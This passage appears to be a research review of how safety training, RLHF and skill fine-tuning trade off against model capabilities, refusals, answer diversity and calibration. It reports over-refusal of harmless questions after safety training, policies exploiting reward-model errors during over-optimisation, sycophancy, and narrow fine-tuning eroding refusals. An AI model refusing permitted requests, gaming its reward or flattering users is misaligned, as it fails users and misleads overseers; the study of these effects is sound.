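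After being trained to refuse with only ten examples from each set, the model responded safely to between 88% and 98% of harmful requests, up from 38%. Xie and colleagues infer that the model already contained the knowledge needed to identify harmful requests and that training only activated it.

But training on ten examples also made the model refuse many harmless questions that sound alarming. The original model answered every question in a set of these, while the ten-example models answered between 30% and 52%. With about 1,000 examples, the figure stayed near 50% for DirectRefusal and STAR-1 and reached 81% for R1-ACT. The full R1-ACT set includes harmless requests that the model should answer, while the ten examples drawn from it were all harmful.

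Lighter training may remove the tax. In one run, Xie and colleagues froze the original parameters, trained a small set of added ones, and lowered the learning rate to a fifth of its usual value. With rewritten DirectRefusal examples, the model scored 98.7% on the three safety collections and 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting reasoning score. It is unclear whether the rewriting or the lighter training produced this result, because the matching run with original examples has exactly the same scores on all three safety collections as the model before safety training. Either that training had no effect or someone copied the wrong numbers into the table.

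This fits the Apertus team's experience with preference training, where gentler settings prevented a large loss in coding.

Xie and colleagues repeated the main comparison on the larger s1.1-32B. Both they and Huang and colleagues trained this model on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of passes. Both teams then measured 35.4% on GPQA, but on MATH500 Huang's team measured 48.8% and Xie's team 74.4%. Xie's team had another language model mark the answers, so some of the drop in mathematics scores that Huang's team reported may come from the marking. After training on rewritten examples, the model scored 47.0% on GPQA and 85.0% on MATH500, compared with 60.1% and 92.6% before any safety training.

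It is unclear whether larger models suffer less. The original DirectRefusal examples took 71 points off the small model's MATH500 score and 18 off the large one's. On GPQA the large model lost more, 25 points against the small model's 14, but the small model had fallen to the level of guessing and could hardly have lost more.

### Reinforcement learning for safety

All these experiments trained the model to imitate refusals that someone else had written, or its own paraphrases of them. Reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it writes itself, which should change its other behaviour less.

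Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR2*, compare the two approaches on models that DeepSeek made by training smaller networks on R1's reasoning. Their own method, SAVeR², begins with a brief stage of supervised fine-tuning on 100 examples. Reinforcement learning follows, and for each harmful request GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gives the response four grades between 0 and 1:

reward = recognises the danger + contains nothing harmful + reasoning and answer agree + offers useful safe advice.

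The same training run includes mathematics, coding and general questions with checkable answers. SAVeR² also adjusts each update so that the part meant to improve safety never works directly against the part meant to improve reasoning. If g_s is the safety update, g_r the reasoning update, and their inner product is negative, the method replaces g_s with

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r.

If g_s = (3, −1) and g_r = (0, 2), their inner product is −2, so the corrected update is (3, −1) + 0.5 · (0, 2) = (3, 0). This removes the component of g_s that opposes g_r and keeps the rest.

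For comparison, Sun and colleagues also trained the same models with PPO and with GRPO, a variant that compares several answers to each prompt. Both used a single reward for safe responses, without the special components of their own method. STAR-1 is the example of imitation, and Alpha-Align is another team's reinforcement-learning method for safety. The table gives average scores on two mathematics tests, two coding tests and MMLU.

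| Safety training | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 65.5 | 73.4 |
| STAR-1 (imitation) | 43.5 | 61.5 | 68.7 |
| PPO | 44.1 | 62.1 | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 44.2 | 61.8 | 72.5 |
| Alpha-Align | 44.0 | 60.0 | 64.4 |
| SAVeR² | 47.4 | 64.8 | 73.8 |

At 14 billion parameters, plain reinforcement learning lowered the five-test average by about one point, and imitation lowered it by almost five. At 7 billion, both lowered it by nearly the same amount. A single AIME problem moves the average by two-thirds of a point, so the gaps at the two smaller sizes mean little.

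The PPO and GRPO models kept their skills while also responding safely. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests written to get past a model's refusals, the 14-billion-parameter versions responded safely at least 95% of the time, compared with 93% for STAR-1. Their written reasoning was worse, though. On a test that examines the reasoning as well as the answer, the 14-billion-parameter PPO model's reasoning passed 12% of the time, compared with 57% for STAR-1. Evidently, a single reward for a safe response did little to train the PPO model to explain what was wrong with the request.

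Alpha-Align also uses reinforcement learning, but it lost nine points at 14 billion parameters, more than imitation did. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that reinforcement learning can lose fewer points than imitation, and much depends on the reward and the data.

SAVeR² had the best averages, with practically no loss at any size. Its results can't settle the question about reinforcement learning, because the method also trains models on the skills that the tests measure. When Sun and colleagues removed the reasoning data from the 7-billion-parameter run, the model solved six fewer of the 166 programming problems in LiveCodeBench. When they removed the correction to the updates, it solved two fewer, which is too small a difference to show that the correction does much. Even with the complete method, this model solved ten fewer problems than it had at the start.

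SAVeR² also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 5% to 48% across three test sets. Adding harmless requests to the training brought this down to 22% but slightly reduced safety. The safety scores in the main comparison match those of the version that refused 48%, so the reasoning scores presumably come from that version too. If so, the model kept its mathematical skill but became much less willing to answer harmless questions.

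### Training a safe model in mathematics

Much of the later work on adding a skill to a safe model goes back to a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* found that further training could weaken a model's refusals even when the new examples contained nothing harmful.

Huang and colleagues found that Qwen-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 17% of the BeaverTails questions, while the three reasoning models they compared with it did so for 60%, 51% and 30%. Among these three, the better a model reasoned, the more often it answered harmfully, but three models are too few to establish a rule.

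Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) asked in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* whether the type of training matters. They compared six models that had learned mathematics or coding through reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers and two, including s1.1-32B, that had learned to reason by imitation. They used five sets of harmful requests to test each model before and after its training.

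On average, reinforcement learning lowered the share of harmful responses by 3 percentage points, and imitation raised it by 25. Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning of this kind avoids the trade-off between safety and capability.

The average makes reinforcement learning look better than it should, because three of the six models were not safe to begin with. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful responses to 63% of the BeaverTails questions, and the two models trained from it did so for 53% and 38%. Using only the models that began as assistants gives a fairer test of whether refusals survive the training. The table shows their percentages of harmful responses on BeaverTails, by far the largest of the five sets.

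| Starting model | Before | Training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3 | Reinforcement learning, coding | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3 | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9 | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9 | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9 | Imitation (s1.1) | 50.3 |

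Reinforcement learning still performs far better than imitation. But the 32-billion-parameter model's harmful responses rose by nearly six percentage points on one set, more than chance would explain. On the other four sets, its results changed by at most 2.5 points in either direction.

Cho and colleagues attribute the result to the checkable rewards, but their comparison can't isolate that cause because the two groups of models also trained on different data. The models trained by imitation copied long reasoning from elsewhere, while the others learned from their own attempts at mathematics problems or programs. Learning from their own attempts might explain the result equally well, and would also fit Xie's finding that examples in the model's own style do less damage.

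They support their conclusion with a mathematical argument. Suppose a model has several ways of answering a prompt. At the theoretical optimum of reinforcement learning,

new probability of each way ∝ old probability × exp(success rate / β),

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If safe and unsafe ways of answering succeed equally often, both grow or shrink in the same proportion and the model stays exactly as safe as before. That should hold for a harmful request during training in mathematics, because a program that checks sums gives no marks to a refusal or to compliance.

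In a real network, training on harmless material can affect refusals, as Qi and colleagues had observed. The argument assumes this doesn't happen, because it treats each prompt separately.

Cho and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the change in safety for cases where the assumption fails. The limit is the square root of the χ² divergence, which measures how far the probabilities have moved. If training raises the probability of one way of answering from 10% to 100%, the divergence is 1/0.1 − 1 = 9 and the limit is 3. The share of safe answers can't change by more than 1, so in this case the limit rules nothing out.

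### Thinking, and the stages of training

A reasoning model could be less safe because of its training or because of the reasoning itself. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes with Qwen3, a family of models whose reasoning users can switch on or off. The parameters stay the same, so training cannot explain any difference in safety between the two modes.

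| Qwen3 model | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Reasoning made every model somewhat less safe, though for the largest model the difference was small enough to be due to chance. These effects are far smaller than the jump from 17% to 60% in Huang's experiment, which suggests that most of that jump came from the training. The comparison is rough because the models, questions and judges all differ.

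Latif and colleagues also tested OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released copies from each stage of training. The developers trained an ordinary assistant and a reasoning model from the same base model. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 3.0% for the assistant and 8.9% for the reasoning model. Preference training by DPO then raised both rates, and a final stage of reinforcement learning lowered them to 3.9% and 7.6%. The reasoning model was consistently less safe, but the two models were trained on different data, and Latif and colleagues caution against attributing the difference to reasoning alone.

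The OLMo developers also released models trained with reinforcement learning on one kind of task, starting directly from the base model. Training on instruction following reduced unsafe answers from 39.0% to 10.3%, while coding reduced them to 25.7% and mathematics to 35.1%. Training on general tasks raised them to 55.7%. Skill training can evidently make a model more or less safe, at least when the model has not yet learned to refuse.

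Restoring lost safety can take very little data. Latif and colleagues used 30 prompts to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer while keeping most of its mathematical accuracy. They made slightly altered copies of the model, scored the copies' answers, and moved the model's parameters towards those of the better copies. They also rewarded helping with harmless requests. The same judge scored the model in training and in testing, so the gain needs an independent check.

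### A few bad examples

The skill data in all of this work were harmless. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) studied the effect of harmful data. Gulati and Raval trained Gemma3-4B, a Google model that accepts images and text, on questions about photographs of people, paired with deliberately prejudiced answers. They then asked it about unrelated images, and another model rated the worst of three answers for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 100.

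The average rating rose from 1.4 to 70.7. On questions without images it was 41.2, so a text-only safety test would have missed much of the damage. When only a tenth of the training examples were harmful, the rating on images was still 39.1, though the paper gives the same figure for a different setting, so one may be a copying error. Further training on harmless answers lowered the ratings, but not to their original levels.

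We can learn little from this about mathematics or coding as such, but it matters for skill training because large datasets are hard to check, and a small proportion of bad examples can do harm well outside their own subject. Gulati and Raval cite earlier research in which models that had learned to write insecure code then gave malicious advice about everyday life.

### When developers train both at once

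Safety and skill are compatible, since several of these models had plenty of both. After the lighter training, s1.1-7B reasoned as well as before and responded safely almost every time. The 14-billion-parameter SAVeR² model kept its mathematics and coding skills. A long stage of training on one narrow kind of example, with nothing to exercise what the model already knows, reliably fails, whether it is meant to add safety to a skilled model or a skill to a safe one.

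Companies that build large assistants have little reason to train a skilled model on refusals alone. Huang and colleagues call their sequence a simplified version of DeepSeek's, and they quote DeepSeek as saying that R1's last stage aimed to make the model more helpful and harmless while also improving its reasoning. OpenAI did something similar in 2022 when it mixed ordinary text into InstructGPT's training and recovered most of the lost benchmark scores. The collapse of a 7-billion-parameter model after five passes over 1,000 refusals is therefore a poor guide to how much RLHF reduces a very large model's skills, since the larger model is also trained by a different method and continues to train on those skills while it learns to refuse.

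The only experiment here on a model of that class is Sun's, which applied SAVeR² to the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters. Safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and responses with safe reasoning rose from 38% to 73%. MMLU fell only slightly, from 86.6 to 85.3, but it is mainly a test of knowledge, and the published comparison for this model has no scores for mathematics or coding, where the smaller models lost most. DeepSeek had also already given R1 its own safety training, so the experiment measures the effect of adding more.

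The small studies are much closer to what happens when someone downloads an open model and adapts it. A hospital or software firm will typically fine-tune the model by imitation on a few thousand examples of its own work, with no safety data. It would be wise to retest the model's refusals afterwards, even if every example was harmless.

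## What changes in a model's answers during reinforcement learning

Saving copies of the policy during a training run and measuring each one can show when the model changed and whether the last part of the training helped. Tests run only before and after training don't show this. Researchers mostly track the preference model's score for the policy's answers and the KL divergence, which grows as the policy's answer probabilities move away from their starting values.

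### Reward and the square root of KL divergence

Bai and colleagues plotted these two quantities against each other. For much of each run, the gain in score was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence:

gain in score ≈ c · √KL.

If the score has risen by 1 when KL reaches 4, then c is 0.5. We should then expect a total gain of 2 at KL 16 and 3 at KL 36, with each extra point requiring a larger increase in divergence than the last.

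The relation follows from how the two quantities respond to a small change in the policy. Suppose the policy gives answer i the probability p_i, and training changes that probability by a small amount δ_i. The probabilities still have to add up to 1, so the changes add up to zero. If answer i has the score r_i, the average score changes by

Σ δ_i · r_i,

which is proportional to the size of the step. When we expand the logarithm in the KL divergence, the first-order terms are just the sum of the δ_i, which is zero. What remains is of second order:

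KL ≈ ½ Σ δ_i² / p_i.

Doubling every δ_i therefore doubles the gain in score but quadruples the KL, so the gain grows as the square root of the KL.

If a policy gives two answers with equal probability, one scoring 1 and the other 0, raising the better answer's probability from 50% to 55% adds 0.05 to the average score and produces a KL divergence of 0.005 from the original policy. Raising it from 50% to 60% adds 0.10 and produces a KL divergence of 0.020.

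The argument holds only if the starting policy isn't already at a peak, where small changes don't affect the score to first order. There is no reason to expect it to be at a peak, because nobody had trained it for this reward.

A KL of 16 is a small change because it is spread over a whole answer. Over 128 tokens, the limit in most of Anthropic's runs, it comes to 0.125 per token, so the tokens the policy writes have become about 13% more probable on average.

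When the team trained and scored policies of different sizes with the same preference models, the scores followed roughly parallel lines as KL increased. Bai and colleagues suggest that a developer could therefore predict the result of training a large policy by training a small one, measuring how much its score rises by a given KL, and adding that gain to the large model's starting score. The smallest policies were unstable, however, and the team had to stop some of their runs early.

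### Old behaviour or new skills

Bai and colleagues also conjecture that as long as the square-root relation holds, RLHF only focuses a model on some of the things it could already do, rather than teaching it new skills. One reason is that Stiennon and colleagues' earlier results on summaries imply a similar curve for rejection sampling, which takes several answers from an unchanged model and keeps the best. Rejection sampling can't teach the model anything, so if RLHF produces a similar curve, it may also be selecting from what the model could already do.

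This is an acknowledged guess, and the straight line is weak evidence for it. A KL of 16 means the policy's typical answers have become e¹⁶, or about nine million, times more probable. An answer that the original model would have written once in nine million attempts barely counts as "existing behaviour".

The square-root relationship can also hold when the policy changes a lot. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse an idealised case in which the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that no policy within a KL of K can improve average quality by more than σ√(2K), and that a good selection method comes close to this limit when it has enough comparisons to learn from. The limit is 2.8σ at a KL of 4 and 5.7σ at 16. Bai and colleagues guessed in 2022 that their line might be an upper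 bound of this kind. If so, a straight line could mean that training is selecting efficiently, however much the policy changes.

A more direct test is to let the base model try each problem many times. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* On a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model was right 56% of the time with one attempt, and the finished reasoning model was right 93% of the time. But with 16 attempts at each problem, every model, including the base model, solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once. For these problems, training mostly made the model more reliable at something it could already do. School arithmetic is easy for modern models, though, and harder problems could give a different result. The reasoning model had also been trained to imitate millions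 of worked examples, so the gain didn't come from preference training alone.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

The square-root line describes the preference model's score, which can keep rising after people would have stopped noticing any improvement, a problem called over-optimisation. The most direct way to detect it is to have people compare copies of the policy from different points in training, but that is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also devised a cheaper test.

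The researchers split the static data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. One model supplied the rewards for training, and the other only scored the policy's answers. Their scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model supplying the rewards gave higher scores than the other. The policy had evidently started to exploit errors specific to the model that rewarded it.

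Larger preference models remained more reliable during training. When each policy was trained against a preference model of its own size, the policies with small preference models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter one. The team also used preference models of different sizes to score policies of all seven sizes at the same point in training. The scores of small and large policies differed more when the preference model was larger, which suggests that larger preference models are better at distinguishing good policies from mediocre ones.

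The test probably detects over-optimisation too late, because the same crowdworkers supplied both halves of the data. If the crowdworkers like answers with made-up web addresses, both preference models will learn to reward those answers, and their scores will agree while the answers get worse. The figure of 150,000 comes from runs with answers of at most 32 tokens, so it isn't a general limit.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. When they trained policies against the smaller models, they could measure the true score at any point in training without human judges.

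The true score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the curve was close to

true score = d · (α − β · log d), where d = √KL.

Here α describes the early gain, and β how quickly that gain erodes. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the true score is 1.6 at a KL of 4, 2.3 at 16 and 3.1 at 100, near its peak, but falls to 2.0 by 400. The smaller reward models' scores grew roughly in line with √KL, as in Anthropic's runs, so a developer who saw only those scores would have no sign that the true score was falling.

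Gao and colleagues suggest one reason why true quality rises less than the reward model's score, and another why it can fall. If the reward model's score is the true quality plus random noise, choosing answers with high scores partly means choosing answers whose noise happens to be positive. When the noise has a third of the variance of the true quality, only three-quarters of each apparent gain is real. This shrinks the gains but doesn't reverse them, at least when true quality and noise both follow a bell curve. A fall in true quality needs another cause, most likely that the policy's answers become unlike anything the reward model has seen. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding extra length well after it has stopped helping.

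The smaller reward models allowed higher true scores when they had more parameters or were trained on more comparisons. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance at any size.

Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best true score at almost the same KL, and the gap between apparent and true score was nearly the same for both. This counts against the possibility that InstructGPT's largest model had the greatest benchmark losses because a large policy finds more ways to exploit a small reward model. But the comparison covers only two sizes, and the gold model measures what people like, which may have little to do with reading-comprehension scores.

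Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting policy. The penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result could depend on their settings, but it is consistent with Bai and colleagues' suspicion that the KL penalty they used in their own training was unnecessary.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these results to DPO and similar methods. With GPT-4 judging quality, the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. A simple quadratic in √KL fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for length did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse.

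Aouad and colleagues also measured how the gain depends on the amount of data. They had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained much smaller reward models on different amounts of this data. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise the gain by only 40%. The fit was very close with clean labels (R² of 0.97 to 0.99) and a little looser with realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels. Plain log M often fitted nearly as well. Under either formula, a developer has to multiply the data many times to get a modest improvement.

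Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL a developer allows should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For Anthropic's 140,000 static comparisons, log M is about 12, whereas the KL in its runs could go well beyond that. But Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged model, without training any policies by reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than selection to reach the same score, so a limit of 12 might stop a reinforcement-learning run much too early.

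### Collecting new comparisons as the policy improves

A preference model also becomes less reliable as the answers get better. Bai and colleagues found that its accuracy dropped when they tested it only on pairs in which both answers had high scores, as a policy's answers do late in training. Such answers are harder to tell apart, and the training data contain few of them.

Their remedy was iterated online training. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers talk to it and compare its answers, and added the new comparisons to the old ones. They then trained a new preference model and a new policy from scratch on the combined data, and repeated the process. Reinforcement learning can make a policy's answers more alike, which leaves workers with less to choose between, so the team gave the workers several versions of the policy at once.

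The final preference model's accuracy fell over the three batches of data, from 74% to 70% to 67%. The same model scored the answers higher in each successive batch, so the fall in accuracy doesn't mean that the later data were worse.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online assistants to those trained on the static data, but the comparison wasn't fair because the online version had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter policies, trained for helpfulness only. One used the 44,000 comparisons from the first batch, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three batches. The total number of comparisons and the training settings were the same for both. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on all three batches.

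This is good evidence that comparisons between better answers are more useful, but the experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of the online batch, because a third of the second policy's data came from rejection sampling. Bai and colleagues also believe that their crowdworkers probably got better during the project, which would make the later comparisons more useful regardless of which model wrote the answers.

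Gao and colleagues calculated how much iteration might help according to their formula. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true score becomes

k · (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)) = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k),

which is higher by β · d · log k. With the made-up values used above, covering the distance to a KL of 100 in five rounds would raise the true score from 3.1 to 7.9. So large a gain is hard to believe. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first, even though the answers are getting harder to judge, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the rounds are short. They did not test it.

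### Less varied answers

Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers more alike. Accuracy benchmarks usually don't detect this because they score each answer separately. The usual reward does not favour variety. At the theoretical optimum that Cho and colleagues used in their safety argument, an answer's new probability is its old one multiplied by exp(score / λ) and rescaled, where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. At Anthropic's value of 0.001, if two answers were equally likely before training and one scored just 0.01 higher, it would become about 22,000 times as likely as the other. Real training moves towards this optimum but stops long before reaching it.

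Rigidly formatted tests can give misleading results for this reason. Bai and colleagues wanted to measure gender bias by comparing how likely a model was to continue "The CEO was a" with a male or a female word. Their RLHF models were more than ten times less likely than models without RLHF to use any gendered word there, so the test was comparing very small probabilities and the result would have been mostly noise. After the team reworded the sentences so that gendered words came naturally again, the large RLHF models' biases closely matched those of the original models sampled at a temperature of about 0.6. Lowering the temperature makes likely words even likelier, so on this test RLHF had mostly exaggerated existing tendencies.

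In another of the team's tests, RLHF made the models write more positively about every racial and religious group included, though it was hard to tell whether the differences between groups had shrunk.

A 2023 paper by Kirk and colleagues is usually cited on the loss of variety. According to *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it found that RLHF models gave less varied output than models with only supervised fine-tuning. This comparison is more useful than one with a base model, because both kinds of model have already learned to behave as assistants. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites the same paper for the other side of the trade-off, that preference training improves performance and generalisation (how well a model handles material unlike its training examples).

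Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety OLMo 3's answers lost at each stage of training. They took 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning, and averaged the distances between the vectors. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage.

| Version | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training (DPO) | After reinforcement learning |
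|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Ordinary assistant | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | not used | not used | 93% |

The same kind of preference training lowered the assistant's score by 23 points and the reasoning model's by 4. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the reasoning model having little variety left to lose. It had learned by imitating the output of only two other models, while the assistant's examples came from more sources. The assistant's supervised fine-tuning also started from the reasoning model's fine-tuned checkpoint, so the two models are not fully independent.

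Because each stage starts from the model before it, the table can be used to trace a loss to a stage of training, but not to separate the effect of the method from that of the data used in that stage. It also doesn't test RLHF in the 2022 sense, since the preference stage was DPO and the reinforcement learning used automatically checkable rewards. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model preserved nearly all the variety, but those models were much less accurate, scoring 50% to 61% on school arithmetic.

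Some of the variety was lost harmlessly, because the models gave fewer wrong answers. A model that gives eight wrong answers in 16 has more varied output than one that is always right. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than a tenth of the drop remained on HumanEval, 38% on the other set of Python problems, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

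For creative writing, the models' answers lost 63% of their variety, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The trained model is therefore better for someone who wants one story, but someone who asks for ten will get rather similar ones. The reasoning model's answers lost even more variety, 78%, in conversations about contested values, where users might reasonably want more than one view.

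Less variety in a model's answers also reduces the benefit of asking the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer. On school arithmetic, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the reasoning model's by only 0.4, although the reasoning model was already 93% accurate and had little room to improve. Repeated attempts can still help after RLHF, as they did for Anthropic's large coding model.

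Developers often include a KL penalty partly to preserve variety in a model's answers, but *Diverse Preference Optimization* reports a claim by Wang and colleagues (2023) that the penalty causes the loss of variety. The claim has some logic, because the penalty is large when a model writes something its starting model almost never would, but small when it stops giving some of its old answers. If a model had ten equally likely answers and now always gives one of them, its KL divergence from the starting model is only log 10, or about 2.3. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's was so weak that it had almost no effect, and the team still found that RLHF narrowed the range of answers.

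### Overconfidence

Calibration matters for a policy's own answers as well as for a preference model's predictions. A model that gives each of 100 answers an 80% probability of being correct is well calibrated if about 80 are correct and overconfident if only 60 are. Accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions. For example, a model that was 60% confident and right 60% of the time may become 90% confident and right 65% of the time. It will score higher on a benchmark, but users will have less idea when to trust it.

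Something like this appears to have happened to GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report on the model for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when accuracy improves. Base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on variety because it treats instruction tuning and RLHF together, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from human preferences.

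RLHF could plausibly make a model overconfident, for the same reason that it makes answers less varied. Suppose a model gives one answer a 70% probability and another 30%, and these probabilities are accurate. If training has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.6, as in Anthropic's gender test, the split becomes 80 to 20. The model has learned nothing new about the question but is now overconfident. If training only sharpened the old probabilities in this way, a user could undo it by raising the temperature. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the temperature did not recover lost variety, so training probably does more than that.

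The 2026 paper on calibration describes causes of poor calibration other than sharpening. Instruction-tuned models are much more confident in an answer when it appears in the conversation as their own than when the user supplies it. RLHF can also make models more sycophantic, so that their confidence follows the user's beliefs. Most benchmarks make calibration worse by giving no marks for "I don't know", while a blind guess on a question with four options scores a quarter of a mark on average. Developers who train for benchmark scores will therefore encourage guessing.

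One possible remedy is to include calibration in the reward. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes subtracting the gap between the model's confidence and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. However, this can reward overconfidence. If a model is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it reports 100% confidence, the average penalty is only 0.30. Squaring the gap would fix this, since the average penalty would be 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Either version requires knowing the right answer, which is often impossible for the open-ended requests that make up most of RLHF's training data.

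## Why benchmark scores fall, and which remedies work

Researchers have proposed several reasons why preference training can lower benchmark scores, and most of these suggest a remedy that also tests the explanation. If a network is forgetting, training it again on some of its old text should help. If its weights have moved too far, moving them part of the way back should help. A remedy that works is only modest evidence for the explanation, because it may work for some other reason.

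### Mixing in the original training text

Ouyang and colleagues tried to repair InstructGPT's losses on reading and translation by continuing to train the model on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. Their method, PPO-ptx, maximises

objective = average over the policy's answers of [r − β · log(π(answer) / π_start(answer))] + γ · average over original text of log π(text).

Here π is the probability the policy gives to a piece of text, and π_start is the probability given by the model it started from. The first average is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, as in ordinary PPO. The second measures how well the policy still predicts passages from GPT-3's training data, and γ sets its weight. The team set γ to 27.8 and used eight passages for every answer the policy wrote, or about two million passages in all. For each small batch, they calculated one set of parameter changes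 from the reward and another from the passages, then combined them.

In the largest model, tested without examples in the prompt, the added text recovered 79% of the points lost on SQuAD and 69% on translation, but only 15% on DROP. Ordinary web text can maintain a model's reading skills but doesn't teach it to give short answers. When the prompt included examples of short answers, the added text recovered 73% of the DROP loss, which is further evidence that wordy answers caused much of the loss without examples.

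Mixing in text did not stop the losses permanently, since the 1.3-billion-parameter model's DROP and SQuAD scores still fell below GPT-3's in the longer run. Either there was too little text, or something besides forgetting also lowered the scores.

A simpler remedy would be to raise β, which strengthens the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues found that this reduced the reward significantly and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores. Measuring the distance from GPT-3 rather than from the supervised model gave similar results. However, they found a value of γ that restored both scores while reducing the reward only slightly. The remedies probably differ because the KL penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts, and training is supposed to change those answers. The pretraining term applies to other text, where the developers want the model to stay as it was.

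PPO-ptx requires the original training data, which most people who adapt an open model don't have. The extra computing is small, and is already included in the figure of under 2% of GPT-3's training compute. Mixing in the original data may also bring back some unwanted behaviour. InstructGPT models were generally more truthful than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, except the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues suggest filtering the data before mixing it in.

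### Averaging the weights from before and after

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared a range of remedies in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, using OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model with public training data. They first taught the model to follow instructions, then trained it on the HH data. They measured losses relative to the instruction-following version, so any loss came from the preference stage alone. Their main training method was rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the highest-scoring of its own answers to each prompt.

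As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation fell steadily. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. The same model could therefore have shown an alignment bonus or an alignment tax on common sense, depending on how long it was trained.

The remedy that worked best was to average the model's weights from before and after preference training:

θ_average = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after.

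If a weight was 0.30 before and 0.50 after, an α of 0.2 gives 0.34. The researchers compared this averaging with stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added parameters (LoRA), penalising changes to the model's predictions, and keeping a moving average of the weights during training. All of these reduced both the tax and the reward. For a given reward, averaging the weights from before and after kept more of the old skills than nearly all the other methods.

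Lin and colleagues also tested replay, which mixes pretraining text into the preference stage, much as PPO-ptx does. Even with four times as much pretraining text as preference data, replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. The replayed text was about 400 million tokens, 0.03% of the model's original training data, and they suspect that so small a sample barely covers some abilities. OpenAI used a larger share of pretraining text and much larger models, so averaging might not have beaten PPO-ptx in OpenAI's experiments.

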